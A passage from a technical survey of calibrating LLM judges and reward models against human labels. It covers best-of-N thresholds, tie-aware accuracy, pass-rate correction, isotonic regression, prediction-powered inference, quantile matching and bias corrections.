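| Single batch of 32, threshold 0 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold 0 | 1,510 | 225 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 1,053 | 63 | 548 |

The study describes a test on 1,000 prompts, but its counts add up to 2,000. The system approved 104 bad responses when it sampled one candidate and 210 when it sampled 32. The rising threshold cut that number by 70 percent, to 63, but also withheld 474 more acceptable responses. That is worthwhile only if showing a bad response is more than about 3.2 times as bad as withholding an acceptable one.

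The standard method in this comparison used the same reward model, so most of the reduction probably comes from the stricter threshold. A developer could also apply that threshold to a single batch of 32. The batches save time, cutting the average from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds with a threshold of 0.

Peng and colleagues tested early stopping against real software tests. They used 94 problems for which at least one of eight recorded attempts had passed and at least one had failed. Choosing among all eight attempts solved 75.5 percent of the problems. Stopping at the first attempt above a threshold fitted to separate labelled data solved 74.5 percent with 48.4 percent fewer attempts. A threshold of 0 solved only 66.0 percent, so a cut-off is worth checking against labels even if zero has a meaning in theory. The method submits the highest-scoring attempt when none exceeds the threshold, so it saves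 computation but doesn't protect users when all the candidates are bad.

### Copies and strict labellers

The choice model assumes that adding another response doesn't change the relative odds of the options already there, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Similar responses violate this assumption. Suppose half of all people would accept a response, so its score should be 0. If labellers see two copies of it, half will still reject both, but the model predicts that only a third will. To fit the actual rejection rate, training has to lower the score to −0.69, which makes a borderline response look unacceptable.

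Near-copies are common when one language model writes all the candidates. Rho and Lee call the assumption a tolerable approximation for their setting and note that similar alternatives would need a more complex noise model. A simpler precaution is to show labellers some responses on their own, since the formula also works for a single response.

The model also assumes that everyone has the same standard for a given prompt. Suppose half of the labellers have a threshold 2 points below the average and half have one 2 points above it. Then 88 percent of the lenient labellers and 12 percent of the strict ones would accept a response at the average threshold. The model gives that response a score of 0, as if everyone found it borderline. Among all labellers, 74 percent would accept a response 2 points better, so it would score about 1.05 instead of 2, but half of the strict labellers would still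 reject it. A product with strict users therefore needs a higher cut-off, or labels from those users.

The film-review experiment can't show how much either problem matters, because its simulated labellers follow the model exactly. Their noise is independent, and they all use a threshold of 0 for every prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the reward model can learn different standards for different prompts, which is one of the method's main attractions.

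### Telling a proper tie from saturation

Equal scores are correct only when people see no difference in quality, so the number of ties alone can't show whether an evaluator is scoring correctly. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of evaluators for research ideas, treats fewer ties as better. It reports that judges restricted to whole numbers often tie on more than 40 to 60 percent of pairs, while its own reward models tie on about 1 percent or less. But if some of the ideas are equally good, a reward model that never ties is ranking them arbitrarily, which the Ties part of RewardBench 2 penalises. An evaluator could also pass Ties by giving every acceptable answer the same score, even on prompts where some answers are much better than others.

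A small set of human comparisons can separate the two cases:

1. Collect about 100 pairs of responses in which both answer the same prompt, score near the top and have equal or nearly equal scores. Add some pairs with clearly different quality to check that the raters are paying attention.
2. Show each pair to two people separately, in random order. Ask which response is better, whether the difference matters, and whether either response is good enough to use.
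3. Count how often the two people choose the same favourite. If the responses are equally good, they should agree about half of the time, and with 100 pairs the figure will rarely exceed 60 percent by chance.

If they agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, there are real differences that the scores don't reflect. People would agree this often if each picked the common favourite about 82 percent of the time. Before blaming saturation, the developer should check that raters weren't just choosing the longer response. If agreement is close to 50 percent and people say the difference doesn't matter, the ties are probably right, and choosing among the tied responses at random preserves variety. If agreement is close to 50 percent but people say the difference does matter, their tastes differ. The average human scores may still be equal, but a single score can't represent everyone's preferences.

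To compare evaluators, a developer also needs a measure that gives credit for correct ties. Researchers who test translation metrics use one, because human ratings of translations often tie. Their tie-aware accuracy is

(pairs in the same order for people and evaluator + pairs tied for both) / all pairs

In an invented example, people see no difference in 40 of 100 pairs and have a favourite in the other 60.

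| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Ties where people see no difference | 35 | 20 |
| Ties where people have a favourite | 15 | 30 |
| Human favourite scored higher | 40 | 27 |
| Human favourite scored lower | 5 | 3 |
| Tie rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy with all ties left out | 89% | 90% |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 75% | 47% |

Evaluators A and B assign ties equally often and look equally accurate when ties are left out. But 70 percent of A's ties are correct, compared with 40 percent of B's, and B's rate is no better than assigning ties at random.

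How a benchmark treats ties can change its published ranking. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video evaluators, VisionReward ties on 21 percent of pairs. It ranks seventh if ties count as errors and second if the benchmark leaves them out. Neither rule gives credit for a correct tie.

Reward models with continuous scores almost never tie exactly. Translation researchers therefore treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than some amount ε, and choose the ε that gives the highest tie-aware accuracy. Choosing ε on one half of the pairs and measuring accuracy on the other half is safer. The best ε depends on how often people judge two responses equal. If people saw no difference in 80 percent of pairs, an evaluator that tied everything would be 80 percent accurate, so a developer should also report how often the evaluator scores the preferred response higher when people have a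 preference.

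## Correcting scores with human labels

A few hundred human labels can remove the bias from an evaluator's average score, or put its individual scores on the scale that people use. But if the evaluator gives good and excellent responses the same score, adjusting that score can't separate them.

### Pass rates

Suppose a judge marks each output right or wrong. Let q₁ be the share of right outputs that it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If a share θ of a system's outputs is right, the judge accepts q₁θ of all outputs correctly and (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) wrongly, so

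observed rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which dates from 1978, and estimate q₀ and q₁ from outputs that people have also marked. Take a lenient judge of programming feedback that accepts 96 percent of valid comments and rejects 25 percent of invalid ones. If it passes 85.5 percent of a model's comments, the true rate is

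(0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.105 / 0.21 = 50 percent

The denominator is small because this judge would pass 75 percent of the comments if all were invalid and only 96 percent if all were valid. A range of 21 points has to represent every true rate from 0 to 100 percent, so an error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by almost five. Errors in q₀ and q₁ grow in the same way. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

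[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate on n judged outputs, and the labelled sample has m₀ wrong outputs and m₁ right ones. The table applies this to a true rate of 50 percent, with 100 labels of each kind and so many judged outputs that the first term vanishes.

| Source of the estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge with q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, corrected | 28% to 72% |
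| Judge with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.70, corrected | 41% to 59% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 43% to 57% |

If the 200 labelled outputs are a random sample from the system under test, a developer would get a better estimate by ignoring both judges and reporting the average of the human labels. By the same formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be right more than 85 percent of the time for the corrected score to be a better estimate than the labels alone.

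Lee and colleagues give a lower figure of about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their example uses the judge in the second row and an observed rate of 30 percent, which is the rate this judge would give a system that is always wrong. The interval is therefore cut off at zero, which makes it narrower. For a system that is right half of the time, an interval of the same width takes about 640 labels.

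The formula is more useful when one labelled sample is used to correct scores for many systems. This requires the judge's two error rates to be the same for every system. The regression that corrected for lenient feedback judges relied on the same assumption.

*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to comparisons between two systems, where a metric's result can be a win, a draw or a loss. Uncorrected metrics agreed with people on only about half of the system pairs. The most common error, on about 30 percent of pairs, was a significant difference where people found none.

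Their model estimates how often the metric gives each verdict when people give a win, a draw or a loss, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the final result. It then requests human ratings in batches until each pair is decided. Across dialogue, translation and summarisation, this method needed about half the usual human ratings and gave the same outcome as a full human evaluation in 95 percent of cases. The model assumes that a metric's errors don't depend on how difficult the input is.

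### Graded scores

For graded scores, a developer can fit a curve that predicts human scores from evaluator scores. Among curves that never fall as the evaluator score rises, isotonic regression finds the one with the smallest squared error. Suppose four bins of equal size, ordered from lowest to highest evaluator score, have average human scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Isotonic regression keeps 0.4 for the first bin and assigns the other three their average, about 0.53.

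1. The second bin's average is higher than the first's, so both stay as they are.
2. The third bin's average of 0.5 is below the second's 0.6. The method merges these bins and gives both their joint average, 0.55.
3. The fourth bin's 0.5 is below 0.55, so it joins them. The average of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.533.
4. Since 0.533 is above 0.4, the method stops. The fitted values are 0.4, 0.533, 0.533 and 0.533.

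In this sample, the fitted curve is flat across the top two bins, so a developer can stop treating a score in the top bin as evidence of higher quality than a score in the second. But the curve can't show which responses in those bins are good. Recalibrating Landesberg's judges this way barely changed the quality of their best-of-N picks.

Too few labels may also produce a flat stretch. With 25 yes-or-no labels per bin, each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the averages of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 could easily come from a rising curve.

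The method can also hide a serious fault. If the four averages are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, the responses with the highest scores are the worst. Isotonic regression can't represent that fall, so it merges the top three bins and gives them all 0.467. The top bin's recalibrated score is then more than twice its true quality, and the fitted curve shows no sign of the problem. A developer should plot the raw averages before fitting the curve.

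### Many judge scores, few human labels

A developer who only needs a system's average quality doesn't have to correct each score. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the labelled outputs to measure the judge's average error and removes it from the judge's average on the rest:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs) + (human average on labelled outputs) − λ × (judge's average on labelled outputs)

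Suppose a judge's scores average 0.80 on 10,000 unlabelled responses. On 100 labelled ones, the judge averages 0.78 and people average 0.62. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.80 + 0.62 − 0.78 = 0.64. The judge's bias cancels because it is added once and subtracted once. This works for any fixed weight λ, even if the judge is poor, as long as the labelled responses are a random sample of the same population.

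Chatbot rankings break this condition if the organisers use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to that case.

The judge's scores reduce the variance of the estimate, and λ controls how much the estimate relies on them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the method to comparisons between translation systems. With the best λ and many more unlabelled outputs than labelled ones, the share of human labels saved is about ρ², the squared correlation between human and metric scores. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels, and one with a correlation of 0.9 saves about 81 percent. If a metric is uncorrelated with human scores, the best λ is near zero, so using the metric does little harm.

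When two systems translate the same texts, ρ is the correlation across texts between the difference in their metric scores and the difference in their human scores. Taking the difference cancels the part of the metric's score that reflects the text's difficulty. A high overall correlation can therefore overstate how useful the evaluator is, as it can in best-of-N selection.

*PRECISE* tested the method on search results with only 30 labelled queries. Estimating the share of relevant results from the human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 300 more queries reduced this to 3.45, about what 50 human-labelled queries would give. With 60,000 more judged queries, the error was 4.45 again. In theory, more judged queries shouldn't increase the error, so these figures are only a rough guide.

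The Amazon team then used 100 labelled queries and about 8,400 unlabelled ones to compare a shopping app's existing search with two ways of rewriting customers' queries. The estimate and a later live test on customers favoured the same version.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combines this correction with isotonic regression. The method fits a curve from judge scores to labels on a small sample, averages the fitted values over all responses, and adds the average remaining error on the labelled ones. Landesberg and Narayan tested it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and GPT-5's scores took the place of human labels, so the results show how well one OpenAI model's scores can predict another's.

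| Measure | Raw judge scores | Isotonic correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a system's average (0 to 1 scale) | 0.083 | 0.022 |
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 95% intervals that contain the true value | 0% | about 95% |

The correction removed most of the error in the averages but hardly changed the ranking of systems, which was fairly easy because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system. The intervals improved the most. Treating the fitted curve as exact gave intervals that contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent required refitting the curve on many resampled sets of labels and adding the correction for the remaining error.

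### Matching the human distribution

Another approach, quantile matching, makes the evaluator's scores as spread out as human ones. It gives each response the human score at the same rank, so if people give 5s to the best tenth of responses, the evaluator's top tenth get 5s too. In tests from November 2026 on five datasets, *Quantiles, Not Points* found that quantile matching cut the median error by 31 percent, to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, and ranked first among 17 methods overall. The median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494 after correction.

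Judge scores can be badly calibrated even after they are matched to the distribution of human scores. Suppose human scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with them. A response with a matched score of 5 is two standard deviations above average, but if the scores are jointly normal, its expected human score is only 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.

The mean squared error of the matched scores is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, no better than giving every response a 3. Predicting the average human score for each judge score would reduce it to 0.75. Quantile matching did well in the November study partly because the study measured absolute errors and the shape of the distribution rather than squared errors.

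Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, show that a shared scale can mean little. They chose 32 conversations between strangers from an existing collection. The speakers had answered surveys about how well their conversation went. They adjusted each judge's scores to match the mean and spread of the survey scores, then applied the same adjustments to 200 customer-service calls, most of them with AI agents. The average distance between the judges' distributions of overall success scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29 points on a 10-point scale.

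The judges now appeared to agree, but they still couldn't reliably tell which calls had gone well. When the agent had done the task better in one of two calls, the best judge picked that call 64.7 percent of the time. Always picking the shorter call was right 65.0 percent of the time, and individual people agreed with the other raters 84.2 percent of the time.

Matching is useful for comparing judges that use the scale differently, or for estimating how many responses people would give each rating. To decide whether a single response is good enough, a developer should use a curve that predicts its average human score.

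### Corrections that can change the ranking

The corrections described so far either keep the evaluator's ranking unchanged or add ties. To improve the ranking, a correction has to use information besides the score. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use response length in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They assume that a reward model's score is a true score plus a bonus that depends only on the response's length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve of score against length over thousands of responses, then subtract the curve from the scores.

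Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 and a long one scores 2.3, but answers of those lengths typically score 1.0 and 1.8. Subtracting the typical scores leaves 1.0 for the short answer and 0.5 for the long one, so the short answer ranks higher. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, by 3.11 points. Reward models with a strong length bias gained the most.

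Instead of using human labels, the method assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones. If people find longer answers to some kinds of questions more complete, the correction removes some deserved credit from their scores along with the bias.

Landesberg and Narayan also tested a version that predicts the label from the judge's score and the response's length, ranks the responses by that prediction, and then applies isotonic regression. This preserves any effect of length that also appears in the labels. The curve fitted in the first step can go down as well as up, so it can also detect labels that fall at the highest judge scores, which ordinary isotonic regression hides. This version raised the share of system pairs in the right order from 91.8 to 94.4 percent, although the typical error in a system's average rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026.

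Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct for the model that wrote the response. They found that reward models overrate some language models, such as a version of Gemma 2 trained on preferences, relative to their standing in Chatbot Arena. The Arena's ratings, called Elo scores, imply how often people should prefer one model to another:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of opponent − rating of model) / 400))

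A model rated 50 Elo points below its opponent should win 43 percent of the time. When a reward model scores a model's responses too highly, CHARM adds an offset to all of that model's scores so that its average win rate against a reference model matches the rate their ratings predict. CHARM then uses the adjusted scores to label new pairs of responses and trains the reward model on those pairs.

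Training with the offset raised Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's score on the chat part of RM-Bench by 5.2 points. Training on the same pairs without the offset added only 0.2 points, so the offset accounts for most of the improvement. A reward model that showed little bias at the start gained almost nothing.

One offset per model is a crude correction because it lowers the scores of that model's excellent responses as much as those of its poor ones. The offset alone wouldn't change best-of-N selection when all the candidates come from one model. The retrained reward model might select a different response if it has learned to discount the style that led to the overrated model's high scores.

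### Using a correction on new material

A correction fitted on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026) with thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was right. The researchers fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another, for 1,176 combinations of judge, answer-writing model and pair of tasks.

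The measure of success was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each probability by one fitted number, which can pull overconfident scores towards 50 percent. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also move all the scores up or down. The table covers the main 448 combinations, which used eight small judges.

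| Correction | Labels from | Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | One other task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other task | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | New task, 16 labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | New task, 16 labels | 0.243 | 9% |

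Correcting scores with 16 human labels from the new task worked better than using 24 labels from another task. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because the constant it adds to the score reflects how many answers were right on the original task.

These judges were so overconfident that any correction towards the middle helped. A judge that always answered 50 percent would have a Brier score of 0.25, and even the best correction in the table is only slightly better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a score of 0.232 before correction. Platt scaling from another task made its score worse by 0.052 on average, while 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.052 and never made it worse. Corrections from another task may therefore be riskier for good judges, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only frontier model in the test.

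The difference in accuracy between two tasks doesn't reliably predict whether a correction fitted on one will work on the other. The correlation between that difference and the change in Brier score was 0.25 in the main test, which could be chance, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Two tasks can have the same accuracy and opposite calibration curves. For example, half of the answers on each task might score 0.25 and the other half 0.75. If 25 percent of the low-scoring answers and 75 percent of the high-scoring answers are right on the first task, its scores are calibrated. If those percentages are reversed on the second task, its scores are badly wrong, even though half of all answers are right on both tasks.

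The audit used automatic checks instead of human labels. Each combination had only 24 test answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

A correction can also fail when a new model writes the answers, even if the prompts stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their curve to one system's responses and tested whether its average error was zero on four others. The curve passed for a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a different system prompt. For the fourth, an unhelpful system, the corrected scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The test also found a significant error when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code. The average error can be zero even when scores are too high at the top and too low elsewhere, so the researchers suggest checking each tenth of the scores separately when more detail matters.

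The safest correction depends on how the new outputs differ from the labelled sample. In a separate test on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, Landesberg and Narayan varied how often the first response won in the labelled sample. It won about 51 percent of the time in the test data. When the labelled sample's rate was 30 or 70 percent, their method was off by 0.14, while the pass-rate formula stayed within 0.007. When the two samples matched, their method had the smaller typical error, 0.009 against 0.032. The pass-rate formula is therefore the better choice if only the share of good outputs has changed, but it fails if the new outputs are harder to judge.

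A new judge always needs a new fit, because its scores may use a different scale from the old judge's. *Quantiles, Not Points* also recommends a separate fit for each task and criterion. None of the paper's methods worked well on a dataset where the marking criteria changed from prompt to prompt.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels a correction needs depends on what it has to estimate. Temperature scaling fits one number, so 16 labels can be enough. For the more flexible methods in *Quantiles, Not Points*, stopping after 100 labels left the error about 9 percent above the lowest it reached, and stopping after 200 left it 5 to 6 percent above. Both fixed stopping points worked better than trying to detect from the data when the error had stopped falling.

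Landesberg and Narayan recommend using 50 to 200 labels to check a correction on a new system. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, 50 labels are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.06, and 200 to within about 0.03. Either number would have been enough to detect the error on the unhelpful system, but neither is enough to reliably detect a bias of 0.02, which may be as large as the difference between two competing systems.

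Combining several judges takes more labels. Seven judges that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of answers, so 200 labels provide fewer than two per pattern on average. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested a table that holds a separate estimate for each pattern against simpler methods, such as a weighted sum of the judges' scores. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget. The table did better on artificial data where the right answer depended on how six judges' answers combined, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. The researchers used separate labels for choosing the judges, fitting the correction and comparing the results, so only some of the labels were available for fitting.

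Random sampling is also inefficient for checking best-of-N, because best-of-N picks the responses with the highest scores, and only about two of 200 random responses will score in the top 1 percent. Labeling some of the picked responses is a better way to measure their quality.

### Noisy and conflicting labels

All of these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes and disagree with each other. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34 percent of about 55,000 human preferences between chatbot responses, and describes those preferences as noisy. Even a judge that always chose the response most people prefer would disagree with some individual voters, so not all of the other 32 percent are judge errors.

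How much rater error matters depends on the correction. If raters' errors average out to zero, they make an estimated average less precise but don't bias it. For a fixed number of ratings, rating more responses once each then gives a more precise average than rating fewer responses twice. For example, if response quality and rater error each have a standard deviation of 1, rating 200 responses once gives a standard error of 0.10, while rating 100 responses twice gives 0.12. Some responses still need two ratings so that the developer can estimate how noisy the labels are.

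Errors in right-or-wrong labels do more damage. Suppose a judge is always right, but people mislabel one output in ten. In a sample where half of the outputs are right, the judge will appear to accept 90 percent of right outputs and reject 90 percent of wrong ones. If another system is right 90 percent of the time, the judge will correctly pass 90 percent of its outputs, but the pass-rate formula will raise this to 100 percent. Prediction-powered inference with labels from the same people would give 82 percent, because it estimates the rate that those people would report. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that annotators have already settled their disagreements.

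More labels can't remove an error that raters share. If most of them prefer confident answers whether or not they are true, a correction that fits their labels perfectly will reproduce that preference. Detecting this error requires a different kind of label, such as an expert's check of the facts.

Some disagreements reflect differences in taste rather than errors, and a single score can't represent those differences. A developer who knows which users a product is for can collect labels from them and fit a separate correction for each group, but this leaves fewer labels for each correction.
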